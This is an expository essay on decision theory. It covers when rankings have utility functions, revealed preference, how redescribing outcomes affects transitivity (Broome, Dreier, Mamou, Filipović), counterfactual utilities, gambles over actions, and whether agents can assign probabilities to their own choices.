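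A complete and transitive ranking can also lack a utility function, but only for some infinite sets of actions. If the actions can be put in a list, even an endless one, every such ranking has a utility function. Dean can go down the list and give each action a number that fits with the numbers already assigned. He can always find one, because there is another number between any two.

The method fails for sets that are too large to list. Suppose the agent can help her friend for any length of time, measured with unlimited precision, and can do so cheerfully or grudgingly. She always prefers to help for longer, and cares about cheerfulness only when the times are equal. This ranking is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. It ranks every pair of options and has no cycles, but no utility function can represent it.

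In Dean's proof, cheerful help would need a higher number than grudging help for each length of time, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different lengths of time can't overlap, because longer grudging help is better than shorter cheerful help. Every interval contains a fraction, so each length of time would need a different fraction. That is impossible, because lengths of time, unlike fractions, can't all be put in a list.

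The economist Gerard Debreu found a condition that excludes such cases. Preferences are continuous in his sense if a strict preference for x over y remains after any sufficiently small change to x or y. (The continuity axiom is a different condition, about mixtures.) The lexicographic ranking violates Debreu's condition, because the agent prefers an hour of cheerful help to an hour of grudging help, but the slightest extra time reverses her preference. Debreu proved that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a utility function on a wide class of sets, including any whose members we can describe by a fixed number of real quantities. The exception has little practical importance, because an agent who measured her time in whole seconds could keep the same priorities and have a utility function.

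### One choice, many choices or a full ranking

In *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Dean says a representation theorem has three parts: a data set, a model, and the conditions under which the data fit the model. So far the data have been a full ranking, but an observer seldom has one.

Suppose we have seen an agent make only one choice. She could have done K, C or L, and she did L. If we give L a utility of 1 and the others 0, her choice maximises utility. This works for any choice from any set of actions, so one choice can never count against the claim that an agent maximises a utility function.

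Choices from several menus can be evidence against the claim that an agent ranks her actions. If she picks K from three actions that include C, but picks C when only K and C are available, no strict ranking fits both choices. When we have seen her choose from every possible menu, two conditions guarantee a utility function. The first is that if she chooses an option from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it. The second is that if she is willing to choose either of two options from a menu, adding more options never leads her to accept one and reject the other.

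We could hardly ever collect that much data, since ten options give over a thousand menus and twenty give over a million. If we observe fewer menus, the agent's choices can satisfy both conditions without fitting any ranking. Suppose we see her choose K over C, C over L, and L over K, and nothing else. None of these menus contains another, so she violates neither condition, but her choices form a cycle.

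Dean therefore replaces them with the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a chain of choices leads from x to y, with each option chosen when the next was available. Then the agent must never choose y and reject x when both are available. For a finite set of options, her choices fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy this axiom.

If the agent may pick at random between equally good options, and we see only what she picks, we can explain any choices by giving every option the same utility. To refute the claim that she maximises utility, we need reason to think that at least some of her choices show a strict preference.

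A purchase can reveal a strict preference if we assume that the shopper always wants more. Suppose she buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less. She must strictly prefer the one she bought, because otherwise she could have bought the cheaper basket, added something to it and been better off. Sydney Afriat proved that if any utility function that respects this assumption fits a finite set of purchases, then a continuous and concave one does too. When economists study choices between gambles, they interpret a concave utility function for money as a dislike of risk. But we can always choose a concave function when we fit one to ordinary purchases, so its shape is not evidence about the shopper's attitude to risk.

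### Games with rankings and games with numbers

Game theorists can analyze many games using only the players' rankings of outcomes. Bonanno's textbook covers a series of games before it introduces lotteries. Sarah, for example, could find a dominant action from her ranking of the outcomes. Rankings are also enough to find a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, which is a combination of actions, one for each player, where no player could get a better outcome by changing only her own action. To check for one, we only compare how each player ranks pairs of outcomes, so any numbers in the right order give the same answer.

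This changes when players use mixed strategies, letting a random device choose their actions. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two places, X or Y. The first would rather meet at X and the second at Y. Each cell gives the first player's utility, then the second's.

| | Second goes to X | Second goes to Y |
|---|---|---|
| First goes to X | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First goes to Y | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

There are two equilibria in pure strategies, one where both players go to X and one where both go to Y. They remain equilibria under any utility numbers that keep each player's ranking of the outcomes the same.

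There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. The second player will randomise only if X and Y are equally good for her. If the first player goes to X with probability p, the second player's expected utility is p × 1 from going to X and (1 − p) × 2 from going to Y. These are equal when p = 2/3.

Now change the second player's utility for meeting at Y from 2 to 3. She still ranks meeting at Y first, meeting at X second and failing to meet last. But the condition is now p = 3(1 − p), so the first player goes to X with probability 3/4. In general, if meeting at Y has utility v, then p = v/(1 + v). The ranking implies only that v is greater than 1, so p could be anything between 1/2 and 1.

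## Counting the action as part of the outcome

An agent who dislikes lying cares about more than the condition of the friendship. We can allow for this by making each outcome a pair, such as "she lied and the friendship thrives", that contains both an action a and its result o. If u(a, o) is the utility of the pair, the utility of the action is

U(a) = Σ P(o|a) · u(a, o).

The simplest version subtracts a fixed penalty c for lying, whatever the result. The utility of L is then 0.70 − c, while C stays at 0.69, so if c is above 0.01, the agent ranks K first, then C, then L. Her ranking shows only that c is above 0.01, and measuring c would require gambles over actions.

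A penalty for lying still can't produce every ranking. L ranks last if c is above 0.01 and first if c is below −0.15, which would mean she enjoys lying. But K stays at 0.85 and C at 0.69 whatever c is, so no value of c ranks C above K.

### Why every ranking fits

If u(a, o) can be any function of the action and the result, and the probabilities for each action are fixed, then every ranking of finitely many actions fits. To prove this, take any numbers v(a) that represent the ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 for the ranking C, K, L. Let u(a, o) = v(a) for every result o. Then

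U(a) = Σ P(o|a) · v(a) = v(a) · Σ P(o|a) = v(a),

because the probabilities of an action's results add up to one.

An agent with these utilities doesn't care what happens to the friendship, but the same ranking also fits an agent who does. If we keep the original utilities of the three results and add 0.2 for cancelling honestly, C gets 0.89, K 0.85 and L 0.70. This agent prefers a healthier friendship and still ranks C above K.

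The philosopher John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) says that if you prefer the result of A to the result of B, and have no intrinsic preference between A and B, it is irrational to prefer B to A. Someone who ranks C above K can escape this constraint by replying that she does have an intrinsic preference for C. So the claim that an agent maximises some u(a, o) rules out no ranking of her actions. To make the claim informative, we have to restrict u, for example by allowing only one adjustment, a penalty for lying that is the same in every situation.

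Cyclic preferences still don't fit, because U gives each action a single number. To make a cycle fit, we also have to include in the outcome what the agent turned down.

### Fruit and holidays

A host offers her guest two pieces of fruit and will eat the one he leaves. He takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. This example is Amartya Sen's, as retold in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018).

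The guest's choices form a cycle, so no utility function over the three fruits fits them. The cycle disappears if we count taking the big apple and leaving the small one as a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving the orange. Suppose the big apple is worth 3, the orange 2 and the small apple 1, and he subtracts 2.5 for taking the larger of two apples. Then the big apple beats the orange by 3 to 2, the orange beats the small apple by 2 to 1, and the small apple beats the big one by 1 to 0.5.

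This description is easy to accept because we know about manners. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Broome gives the example of a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays home, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering. He doesn't see choosing Rome over mountaineering as cowardly, because it seems to him cultured. His preferences therefore form a cycle.

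Again we can remove the cycle by splitting an outcome. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are different outcomes, Maurice can rank all four without contradiction:

1. home instead of Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home instead of mountaineering

### How redescription can empty transitivity

Broome worried that anyone's preferences could be made consistent this way. Filipović illustrates the problem in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) with an investor called Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His best explanation is that he hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as consistent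 as Maurice's.

Any set of choices between pairs of options can be made to fit a utility function if we describe each outcome as "x instead of y". Each outcome then appears in only one choice, so no two choices can conflict, and we can assign a utility of 1 to the outcome the agent chose and 0 to the one she rejected. With ten options, for example, there are 45 choices and 90 outcomes.

This matters most for moderate Humeans. David Hume held that no preference is irrational by itself, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate transitivity. But if we can always redescribe the outcomes, nobody's choices ever violate transitivity.

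Broome's remedy is to distinguish outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His second version, which has the same effect, lets us split outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires indifference between any two that don't differ in such a way. Herb's two Fiat outcomes give the same return, which is all he wants, so he has no justification for preferring one to the other and his cycle remains.

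Mamou thinks the remedy treats Maurice's two ways of staying home as the same outcome, which would make him irrational. Filipović thinks it implies that Maurice is rational if staying home when he could go mountaineering really is cowardly, because cowardice makes the outcome worse. Filipović's reading fits the principle better, since we can't say whether a difference justifies a preference until we know what the difference is.

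Either way, a Humean can't accept the remedy, because it implies that some preferences are irrational on their own. Broome concluded that a Humean must give up either constraints on practical preferences or Humeanism.

The remedy is also hard to apply. Filipović imagines that if Maurice stayed home after refusing to visit some mountains, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly, rather than cowardly. If feeling silly justifies the distinction, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of one pairing doesn't. If feeling silly doesn't justify it, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something he cares about. The principle was supposed to tell us whether his preference is reasonable, but we seem to need a view about that before we can apply it.

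### Preferences that no choice could reveal

In *Rational preference*, James Dreier tried to keep decision theory as a Humean account of practical rationality. He answered Broome that transitivity still has consequences after we split the outcomes, because the new outcomes have to fit into one ranking.

Maurice prefers "home instead of Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. If his preferences are transitive, he must also prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if the alternative were mountaineering, staying home would be "home instead of mountaineering". Dreier called such preferences non-practical and thought people could discover them by imagination. Maurice can ask himself whether he would rather stay home than go mountaineering if staying home were not at all cowardly. If he would, he passes this test, but if he would still rather go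 mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even when the two ways of staying home count as different outcomes.

Maurice probably passes, since mountains frighten him and only the thought of cowardice makes him go. Dreier also thought that Maurice must care about what he turns down. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were cyclic, or had noticed and didn't mind, they would be irrational.

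Mamou objects using the example of Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying home. She loves Rome even more, so she prefers it to mountaineering. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed home, she gets homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Nothing in this story suggests that she would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, so she seems to fail Dreier's test even though her preferences make sense.

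However, Mauricette fails the test only because it splits the wrong outcome. Rome is the outcome that changes for her, since it is worse when she could have stayed home. If we split Rome instead, she ranks "Rome instead of mountaineering" first, then mountaineering, then home, then "Rome instead of home". The test is then whether she would prefer Rome to home if Rome didn't make her homesick, and presumably she would. Mamou considers a repair of this kind, in which agents check all their preferences that depend on the alternatives. He objects that this is a lot to ask, and that it puts the burden of proof on Maurice rather than on whoever doubts his description.

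Filipović's more serious objection is that Herb can pass Dreier's test as well. Herb likes "Fiat instead of Renault", so he may well prefer it to Volkswagen, and to "Fiat instead of Volkswagen". If he has these extra preferences, his full ranking is transitive. Transitivity therefore isn't completely empty, because someone could fail the test. But the test excludes no pattern of actual choices, since for any pattern there are non-practical preferences that would complete it into a transitive ranking.

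### Who decides what belongs in an outcome?

Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people want things for their properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him, so the prospect has one property he wants and one he doesn't. Decision theory starts from attitudes to whole prospects, so on Pettit's view it needs a rule from outside the theory for when two prospects are the same. He thought the rule should come from the properties we count as reasons in our everyday understanding of people.

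Staying home is cowardly for Maurice only when he could have gone mountaineering, so staying home with that option and staying home without it are different outcomes. For Herb, we would have to ask whether anyone can intelligibly want shares because of what else was on sale. Mamou finds this appeal to everyday psychology unsupported. The appeal at least gives different answers for Maurice and Herb, but it relies on something outside the axioms to decide what counts as an outcome.

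Mamou accepts that last consequence and thinks it answers Broome. Anyone who applies decision theory, he says, assumes that the description of the problem already includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook problem about bets on the colour of a ball, for example, we assume that you care about the money and not about the colour. Maurice can't claim that both the three-outcome description and the four-outcome one include everything he cares about. He is irrational if three outcomes are enough, but not if he needs four. We can use decision theory to judge his preferences under each description, but the choice between descriptions falls under a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out.

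The usual interpretation of an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, about a disease expected to kill 600 people, relies on the same assumption. Most subjects prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. Yet most prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 will die. The numbers of deaths are the same in both versions, so theorists usually call these answers inconsistent. Mamou points out that they are inconsistent only if the subjects care about nothing except how many people live or die.

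Mamou also asks whether Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem. In that theory, the desirability of staying home is a probability-weighted average of its desirability when it is cowardly and when it is not. Suppose Maurice assigns 4 to staying home without being a coward, 3 to Rome, 2 to mountaineering and 1 to staying home as a coward. If he thinks staying home is as likely as not to be cowardly, it averages 2.5, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering. But he still chooses home over Rome and mountaineering over home, because once he knows his alternatives, he also knows whether staying home would be cowardly. Jeffrey's averages are consistent across descriptions, but Maurice still has to decide which description fits his choice.

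### Filipović's case against all the restrictions

Filipović argues that every restriction on redescription has one of two faults. If the agent's own interests determine which differences count, as Mamou's assumption implies, then the same interests determine both how outcomes are ranked and how they are split. If Fiat belongs in two places in Herb's ranking, something about the alternatives matters to him, and that is a reason to split Fiat in two. As a result, almost nobody's preferences will turn out to be intransitive.

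If instead a standard outside the agent's interests determines which differences between outcomes count, as on Broome's view, then we need a further theory of what is worth caring about, and rationality is no longer just a matter of consistency. Two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons and only one of them be rational, because staying home is cowardly where one lives but respectable where the other lives. This is a problem for a Humean, but it would hardly trouble Broome, who set out to prove something close to it.

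Filipović adds that the money pump argument can't justify transitivity for finely described outcomes. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to exchange Rome for staying home. Someone then offers him mountaineering again. Staying home after refusing this offer would be cowardly, so it counts as a fourth outcome, which he ranks below mountaineering. He therefore pays a third time and is back where he started with less money, even though his ranking of the four outcomes is transitive. Broome thought this trick was unfair, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. Even if the trick is unfair, Maurice's transitive ranking doesn't protect him from it, so protection from such tricks can't be the reason to rank finely described outcomes transitively.

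Filipović himself proposes describing outcomes coarsely, as things that people can choose and exchange whatever the alternatives are. Maurice then has three outcomes and his preferences really are cyclic, but Filipović accepts that they may still be rational. If all three holidays are acceptable to Maurice, he can take the first one that comes up. He will need some such rule, because no utility function can represent cyclic preferences.

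Under the proposal, an action can still count as part of the outcome. Filipović allows outcomes to differ in their history, so $100 that a person stole is a different outcome from $100 that she was given. A friendship that survives a lie can likewise differ from one that survives an honest refusal, because L is a lie whatever else the agent could have done. The penalty c is therefore compatible with coarse outcomes in his sense, but distinguishing Maurice's two ways of staying home is not.

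### Utilities that depend on what would have happened

Sometimes people care about what would have happened if they had acted differently. A doctor who takes "do no harm" seriously may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to lose a patient the drug would have saved. To express this, her utility function must depend on her decision, what happens, and what would have happened under the other treatment. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) examines whether such preferences can satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

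They were responding partly to Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who had used Russian roulette to argue that such utilities give absurd advice. In the example, a player must choose between two guns, the first of which kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. Suppose he gets utility 1 for choosing the first gun when only the second would have killed him, 1/2 for choosing the second when only the first would have killed him, and 0 otherwise. If the guns are independent, the first has expected utility 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second has 1/2 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so to maximize expected utility he should choose the first gun, even though it is more likely to kill him.

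Koch and colleagues reply that a preference based on the same numbers can be sensible in other cases. Suppose a judge can release defendants or demand bail. Bail prevents a new arrest for 1/7 of them but causes one for another 5/42, who would otherwise have avoided one. A judge who minds causing harm twice as much as failing to prevent it may prefer release, although it leads to slightly more new arrests. Strange preferences can also arise without counterfactual utilities. An ordinary u(a, o) that assigns 1 to survival but subtracts more than 1/42 for choosing the safer gun also ranks the deadlier one higher.

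An agent who maximises the expected value of a counterfactual utility function satisfies all four axioms if each outcome lists the decision, the result that every available decision would have had, and background facts about the person affected. The theorem applies to lotteries over these outcomes as it does to any others. The agent's preferences can violate the axioms when we look only at what actually happens.

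Koch and colleagues study two projections, which are ways to get from the larger space back to preferences between lotteries over realised outcomes. In the menu-dependent projection, the agent compares each option only with the others on the current menu. This can produce cycles, for example when three lotteries each give one of three prizes with equal probability and the agent wants to maximise her chance of beating the lottery she turned down.

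| Lottery | Possible prizes | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | beats B with probability 5/9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | beats C with probability 5/9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | beats A with probability 5/9 |

She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, although all three have an average prize of 5. As with Maurice, there is no cycle on the larger space, because "B instead of A" and "B instead of C" are different prospects, with expected utilities of 4/9 and 5/9.

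In the context-dependent projection, the agent evaluates every option against a fixed set of lotteries, including any not on the current menu. Each option then has one value, so her preferences can't cycle. But her preference between two options can depend on a third that she can't choose. In one of the paper's examples, lottery A gives 1 for certain and B gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent values A at the chance that a third lottery, C, gives 0, and values B at its own chance of giving 1. If C gives 1 with probability 1/4, A is worth 3/4 and B is worth 1/2, so she prefers A. If C gives 1 with probability 3/4, A is worth 1/4 and she prefers B.

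This projection can also violate independence. Suppose C still gives 1 with probability 1/4, but she values C at 5/8. She then prefers A to C and C to B. But B has the same probabilities as a mixture of A and C with weights 1/3 and 2/3, since 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2. Because she prefers A to C, independence requires her to prefer this mixture, and therefore B, to C.

To get back to ordinary utilities, Koch and colleagues add another axiom. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two prospects if she makes the same decision for certain in both, the background facts are the same, and the realised result has the same probabilities, even if the prospects differ in what would have happened otherwise. With this axiom and the usual four, utility depends only on the decision, its result and the background facts. Leaving aside the background facts, this is u(a, o), so the agent may still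 dislike lying. A stronger axiom requires indifference even when the decisions differ, as long as the results have the same probabilities. Utility then depends only on the result, so the agent has outcome-only preferences.

### Regret and the Allais choices

The same approach can accommodate the majority answers in Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem, where people take a certain 3,000 over a 0.8 chance of 4,000 but reverse their preference when both chances are a quarter as large. Koch and colleagues use a formula from the decision theorist David Bell, who added regret to the value of money. If the chosen lottery pays y and the other would have paid z, the utility is

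y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)),

where λ is positive and a higher λ makes large regrets much worse. The agent regrets a loss more than she enjoys a gain of the same size.

In the first pair, someone who gambles has a 0.2 chance of getting nothing and knowing that she could have had 3,000. If she takes the certain sum, the most she can miss is 1,000. In the second pair, either choice may leave her with nothing while the other lottery pays. If the lotteries are independent, she misses 3,000 with probability 0.2 by choosing the larger prize, and 4,000 with probability 0.15 by choosing the smaller one. When λ is large enough, missing 4,000 is enough worse than missing 3,000 that she chooses the larger prize. Koch and colleagues find that any λ of at least 0.003 predicts the majority choice in both pairs.

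These answers violate independence on realised outcomes, but not on the larger space. On that space, the first decision makes up only 1/16 of the second, and the other 15/16 differs between the two options because it includes which lottery the agent chose. So independence doesn't connect her two answers.

This proves that such utilities exist, but it is weak evidence that people have them. Even with the smallest λ that works, missing 4,000 is about as bad as losing 10,000, and it is hard to believe that someone deciding about sums of this size would see it that way. Koch and colleagues don't claim that people ought to have these utilities. Like Mamou, they leave it to the decision-maker to say which outcomes matter.

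### Preferences over combinations that nobody could face

Finer outcomes make it easier for an agent's actual choices to satisfy the axioms, but they also require her to have many more preferences. In the promise example there are nine pairs of action and result. Two of them never occur, because keeping the promise never ends the friendship and lying never merely strains it. To satisfy the axioms over pairs, she must still rank the pair "keep the promise, lose the friend" against every other pair and every lottery over the pairs.

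When outcomes include what the agent turned down, there are some pairs of outcomes he could never choose between, even in principle. Maurice's four outcomes make six pairs, and he can face only three of them. If we split each of ten options according to which of the other nine he turned down, the 90 outcomes make 4,005 pairs, and he could face only 45 of them. Savage's theory has a related difficulty with acts that nobody could perform.

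Koch and colleagues require the doctor to rank every policy in every possible population. These include "oracle" policies, which give the drug to exactly those patients whom it would save. No doctor can carry out such a policy, because she sees only the outcome of the treatment she gives. Koch and colleagues include these comparisons because the utilities are not fully determined without them. If the doctor ranks policies for only one known population, we can add any amount to the utility of both treatments for, say, patients who would survive either way, without changing her ranking. We then can't learn from her choices how she compares those patients with patients who would die either way.

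An observer who has watched Maurice make all three of his choices can't tell whether he prefers "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, and Maurice may never have thought about it. Perhaps he can fill in his missing preferences by imagination, as Dreier would say.

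## Gambles over actions

An agent's ranking of the actions K, C and L gives their order but not how far apart they are. To find the distances, we can ask her about gambles over actions, in which a random device picks the action she performs. If her preferences over all such gambles satisfy the four axioms, the theorem applies with the actions as the outcomes, and each action gets a utility on an interval scale.

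Suppose the agent's penalty for lying, c, is 0.09. Keeping the promise (K) then has utility 0.85, cancelling honestly (C) 0.69 and cancelling with a lie (L) 0.61. C is 0.08 above L, and K is 0.24 above L, so C is a third of the way from L to K. The agent is therefore indifferent between C and a gamble in which she keeps the promise with probability 1/3 and lies with probability 2/3:

1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 0.61 = 0.69.

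An observer who doesn't know these utilities can infer their relative spacing by varying the chance of K in a gamble between K and L until the agent is indifferent between the gamble and C. If that chance is 1/3, the step in utility from C up to K is twice as large as the step from L up to C. The utilities of K, C and L could then be 3, 1 and 0, or any other numbers with steps up in the same ratio.

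### Finding the penalty for lying

To work out c, the observer also needs the utilities of the outcomes. He already has s = 0.7 for a strained friendship, from the gamble on the friend's posting abroad, so he knows that K is worth 0.85, C is worth 0.69 and L is worth 0.70 − c. If q is the chance of K that makes her indifferent, then 0.69 = 0.85q + (0.70 − c)(1 − q), which gives

c = (0.01 + 0.15q) / (1 − q).

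Her answer of 1/3 gives c = 0.09. An answer of 1/2 would give 0.17, and an answer of 0 would give 0.01, the penalty at which L and C are equally good.

If the observer had not measured s first, he could have inferred from her answer only that c = 0.65 − 0.8s. An agent with s = 0.7 and c = 0.09 would answer 1/3, and so would one with s = 0.8 and c = 0.01, who hardly minds lying and assigns a strained friendship a higher utility.

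The method also finds only an average penalty if the agent minds a successful lie less than one that her friend discovers. The c in the formula is then 0.7 times the first penalty plus 0.3 times the second. To measure them separately, we would need gambles with different chances of discovery.

### When the two scales agree

Actions now have two sets of utilities. One comes from the outcomes, through the formula U(a) = Σ P(o|a) · u(o). The other, V, comes from gambles over the actions. The two agree, up to the choice of zero and unit, if the agent satisfies the axioms and its preferences, including those over gambles, depend only on outcomes.

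To prove this, let g(a) be the probability that a gamble g gives action a. The gamble leads to outcome o with probability Σₐ g(a) · P(o|a). Since the agent cares only about outcomes, g is exactly as good to her as a lottery that gives the outcomes those probabilities. She therefore ranks gambles by

Σₒ [Σₐ g(a) · P(o|a)] · u(o) = Σₐ g(a) · [Σₒ P(o|a) · u(o)] = Σₐ g(a) · U(a).

So the expected value of U reproduces her ranking of gambles over actions. The expected value of V does too, because we constructed V that way. By the theorem, two functions whose expected values reproduce the same ranking can differ only in zero point and unit, so V = αU + β for some positive α.

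For example, an outcome-only agent whose s is 0.7 values K at 0.85, L at 0.70 and C at 0.69. The value of L is 1/16 of the way from that of C to that of K, so she should be indifferent between L and a gamble with a 1/16 chance of K and a 15/16 chance of C. An observer could predict this without asking her anything about actions.

The proof assumes that P(o|a) is the same whether the agent picks the action or a device picks it for her. This could easily be false. For example, a friend may be more hurt to learn that the agent rolled a die to decide whether to help than to be refused outright.

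If the agent doesn't have outcome-only preferences, U and V can differ. When c is 0.09, L is just above C under U but well below it under V. When c is only 0.005, both give the order K, L, C, but L is 1/32 of the way from C to K under V, compared with 1/16 under U. Her answers about gambles therefore reveal a dislike of lying that her ranking of the actions doesn't show. They can't reveal everything she dislikes about her actions, though. If each of the three requires an equally awkward phone call, the calls lower all three utilities by the same amount and don't change her answers about gambles.

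### Dice, delegation and bets

There are at least three arrangements that someone might call a gamble over actions.

The agent might roll a die to choose her action, but she can then ignore the result. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, notes that people can often renege in this way, and also that someone might penalise them for randomising. Our agent has a good reason to renege if the die selects the lie, because she values keeping her promise at 0.85 and lying at 0.61. More generally, an agent who maximises expected utility never does better by obeying a die than by performing her best action. The question we used to find c is therefore hypothetical: which would she take if she had to choose between C and the gamble and could not simply do K?

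Alternatively, chance could assign the action. The agent might set up her phone to send her friend either a confirmation or an invented excuse, depending on a random number. She can't take back the excuse once the phone has sent it. But this works only for actions that something else can complete for her. If the phone sends the confirmation, she still has to turn up and help.

Finally, somebody could offer her a bet on what she will do, such as money if she lies. She chooses freely, with no device involved, and any probability in the bet has to be her own estimate of what she will choose.

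Only the first two arrangements are gambles over actions in the sense that the theorem needs, because in both the device supplies the probabilities.

### Is it the same lie if a coin chose it?

We can use a gamble to measure the utility of L only if lying because of how a coin or die lands is the same action as lying by choice. Whether they are the same depends on why the agent objects to lying.

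If she objects to deceiving her friend, it makes no difference how the lie came about, and we get the right answer of 0.09.

She might instead feel that half of what makes lying wrong is the decision to deceive, and that letting a die decide removes that half. A lie the die picks then lowers her utility by 0.045, to 0.655. She is indifferent between C and the gamble when the chance of K is about 0.18, which gives c = 0.045. This is correct for lies the die picks, but half the true figure for lies she chooses herself. She would rather roll a die that picks lying 99 times out of 100 than simply choose to lie.

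She might instead object to being willing to lie, and feel the full penalty of 0.09 as soon as she accepts any gamble that might make her lie. The chance of K must then be 8/15 for the gamble to be as good as C, so we calculate a penalty of about 0.19, more than twice the true 0.09.

This last agent also violates independence. She prefers C to L, so she should prefer an even gamble between C and L to L itself. But she values the gamble at (0.69 + 0.70)/2 − 0.09 = 0.605 and L at 0.61. She incurs the full penalty by accepting any chance of lying, and the lie has slightly better results than honesty.

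We could restore independence by counting "lying because the die said so" as a separate action, as we split Maurice's two ways of staying home. But then the gamble doesn't contain L, and we learn nothing about L from her answer. The theorem doesn't determine which description is right. An observer can at least test whether the die itself matters to her, by checking whether different gambles give the same value of c and whether her preferences change abruptly when she goes from simply choosing an action to following a die that almost always selects it.

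### Betting on one's own choice

We usually measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the odds at which she would bet on it. Spohn (1977) and the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that this can't work for the actions she is choosing between. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs their arguments and disputes the conclusion that a deliberating agent assigns no probabilities to her options.

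Spohn argues that only the net gain from such a bet matters, not the odds. Suppose our agent can bet that she will lie, with all amounts measured in utility. One bet has a stake of 0.5 and a prize of 0.8 if she lies. Taking it and lying gives her 0.61 + 0.3 = 0.91, which is more than the 0.85 she gets from keeping the promise, so she should take the bet and lie. Another bet has a stake of 0.25 and a prize of 0.4. Taking it and lying gives her only 0.76, so she should refuse it and keep the promise. The stake is five eighths of the prize in both bets, but she accepts one and refuses the other, so no odds separate the bets she accepts from those she refuses.

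Rabinowicz objects that this argument assumes she is certain to lie once she has taken the first bet, while the defenders of the view also say that a deliberating agent can't be certain what she will do. He repairs the argument by assuming only that she thinks she would probably take the bet and lie. The offer itself then makes lying more probable, so her response to it can't measure how probable lying was before. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, say more simply that the bet just adds a reward to one of her options.

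In Levi's argument, an agent whose best option is to keep her promise is offered a bet that she will keep it. If she takes the bet and keeps the promise, she gains at any price below the prize and loses nothing at a price equal to it. So she should be willing to pay almost the whole prize. If her betting odds show her probabilities, she must be certain that she will keep the promise. But according to Levi, an option that she is certain she won't take isn't open to her. Only her best option would then be open, and principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. To avoid this, Levi gives up assigning probabilities to the actions the agent is choosing between.

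Rabinowicz replies that being ready to keep the promise and bet on it doesn't mean being ready to make the bet on its own. He gives the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to swerve and accelerate together but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that this doubt doesn't arise because the agent controls both the action and the bet. If she has to consider the bet by itself, she is no longer deliberating about the action. He also says that his claim is weaker than Rabinowicz suggested. He accepts that an agent can coherently have probabilities for her own options, but he thinks the probabilities are useless because she can't use them to set betting odds or calculate expected utilities.

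Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting odds on her options, but concludes that she can still have probabilities for them. He describes an unusual arrangement that might still connect probabilities to bets. The agent commits herself to a bet without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it, so the commitment gives her no new motive to act. If P is her probability for the action, buying a bet with prize S at price C is worth PS − C to her, and selling it is worth C − PS. Unless C = PS, one of these values is negative, so an agent who guards against the worse of the two accepts only at that price, which reveals P. Rabinowicz admits that agents are very rarely so uncertain about which side of a bet they will get.

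The argument Spohn finds most persuasive, which doesn't mention bets, is that an agent picks the action she likes best however probable it is, so the probabilities she assigns to her own actions don't affect her choice. Rabinowicz replies that these probabilities do no harm. If the agent had good evidence yesterday that she would keep her promise, it would be odd if she had to discard it when she starts to deliberate. The probabilities might even be useful, since she can spend less time on options she is unlikely to take.

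In a further reply from 2002, which Liu and Price quote, Joyce agreed that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always a bad argument, and that wagers can't measure these probabilities in the usual way. But he thought this made them hard to measure, not incoherent. For Joyce, an agent's beliefs about her own decision are self-fulfilling and help to explain how deliberation leads to action. Liu and Price argue that much of his disagreement with Levi is about words, because Joyce counts as a belief what others would call a partly formed intention. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the arguments from agency and from betting, among others, and suggests many uses for the probabilities. Vavova summarises him as holding that denying they exist has absurd consequences.

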